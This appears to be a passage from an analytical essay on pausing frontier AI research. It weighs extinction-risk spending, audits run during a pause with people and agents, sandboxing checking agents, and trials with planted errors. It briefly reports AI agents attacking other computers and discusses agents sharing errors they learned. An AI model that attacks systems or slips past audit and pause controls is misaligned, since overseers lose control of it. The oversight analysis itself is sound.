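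A skeptic expected a one-year pause to achieve little, because safety research depends on feedback from using AI in the real world. Greenblatt replied that very fast progress would also break this feedback, since people would have no time to learn from one system before the next arrived. His proposal lets existing systems stay in use and stops only the growth of general ability.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that the best amount to spend on such work depends heavily on how effective it is. Its main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction, half of it avoidable, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the avoidable part. Under those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of income on reducing the risk every year for a decade. By the paper's formula, the best amount to spend is zero if a year's income would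 remove less than about 15% of the avoidable part.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about this kind of effectiveness. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate an international slowdown. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei suggests, American companies could gain much of the benefit without such an agreement.

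### Stopping the agents without stopping the checks

In an automated research program, the agents that produce new results may also do most of the checking. Switching them all off stops errors from spreading, but it can leave too few people to find the errors. The overseers could instead pause new research and keep some agents running to repeat experiments, search records and test old conclusions.

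Gan's scenario shows how much this choice could matter. The table shows how a 12-month pause affects the hazard from later models, assuming safety research is as productive as in Gan's main case.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Fall in later hazard |
|---|---|
| Customers only, with no safety research | None |
| The usual 5% on safety research | 64% |
| All of it on safety research | 94% |

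More computing power has diminishing returns here as well. Raising the share from 5% to 100% only shortens the time needed to halve later hazard from 8 months to 2.9 months. Most of the benefit comes from continuing the safety research at all.

The same comparison applies to an audit. Suppose an audit that catches 60% of contaminated programs would take people and agents one month together, or people alone six months. Each month of the pause costs 1. At a suspicion of 5%, the joint audit is worth 1.7 more than continuing, while the six-month audit is worth 3.3 less. No level of suspicion would justify the longer audit, because at that cost it would have to catch more than 67% of contaminated programs.

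People could also stop after one month and accept a weaker audit. If they would catch 30% by then, the audit is worth 0.35 more than continuing. Keeping the agents to help is then better unless the expected harm they do during the pause exceeds 1.35.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If AI accounts for at least half of the increase, a full stop that removed the agents would slow the work by at least a quarter. That minimum would be 12% at the low end of METR's range for the current rate (1.3 times the earlier one) and 33% at the high end (3 times). Checking could slow much more, because Lermen's thousand readers could cover only a ten-thousandth of what 10,000 agents write.

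Agents are not yet good at every part of the job. In tests that Newsroom America describes, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People should therefore design the tests and judge the conclusions, while agents do the repetitive work.

The checking agents may also share the error, because an agent that learned from a faulty result could accept that result when checking it. The overseers can reduce this risk by using a checkpoint from before the suspected error entered, or a model from another developer.

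Checking can also produce new research. An agent rerunning an experiment may discover a faster training method, which other agents may start using. To keep the program paused, the overseers should have the agents work in a separate copy of it and keep anything they discover out of the main program until the audit ends. A government would find this harder to enforce, which is why the AI Futures Project's simplest pause omits safety research.

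A full stop is better when the overseers worry more about what the agents might do than about errors in their results. If agents are attacking other computers, as OpenAI's did, letting them continue running checks prolongs the danger. But when the worry is a faulty benchmark or a wrong conclusion, the overseers can usually stop the agents from producing new results and keep the checks running.

### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

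A trial with planted errors could settle much of the dispute over complete halts. Laboratories could give the same flawed research to people alone, agents alone and mixed teams, and record how many errors each group finds per week. If mixed teams find hardly more than people alone, switching off the agents would barely slow the search for errors. The trial should include errors that the agents have learned to accept.

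Laboratories could measure how much a pause delays their work by forecasting the dates of their next milestones beforehand and comparing the forecasts with the actual dates. OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer of 2026 was an opportunity to do this. Other events also affect the dates, so each comparison would be rough, but several could show whether a lost week usually delays results by a week or a day. Tracking real work as well as benchmarks would help to distinguish Naam's view from the faster trend.

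The productivity of safety research is harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe a falling risk of catastrophe. Researchers could instead train two versions of a model, one with the safety methods discovered in the past month and one without, and compare how often they fail on hidden tests. If the older methods leave a failure rate of 10%, Gan's fitted productivity would imply a rate of about 9.2% after another month of research. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 20,000 test cases for each version, which agents could run but people probably could not. The result would only be a proxy, since fewer ordinary failures need not mean less risk of catastrophe.

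Laboratories could better estimate how much lead a halt would lose if they knew how quickly rivals could verify it and whether they would respond. Companies could rehearse a halt by stopping an agreed part of their work at a random time and recording how long outside inspectors take to confirm it. Governments could track how much Chinese progress slows when American companies withhold new models. This would help show whether an American halt loses closer to 10 or 20 days of lead per month.

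Rivals and regulators must also be able to see the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Laboratories could agree in advance to publish a few figures that reveal little about their methods, such as the share of planted errors found and the delay each pause caused.
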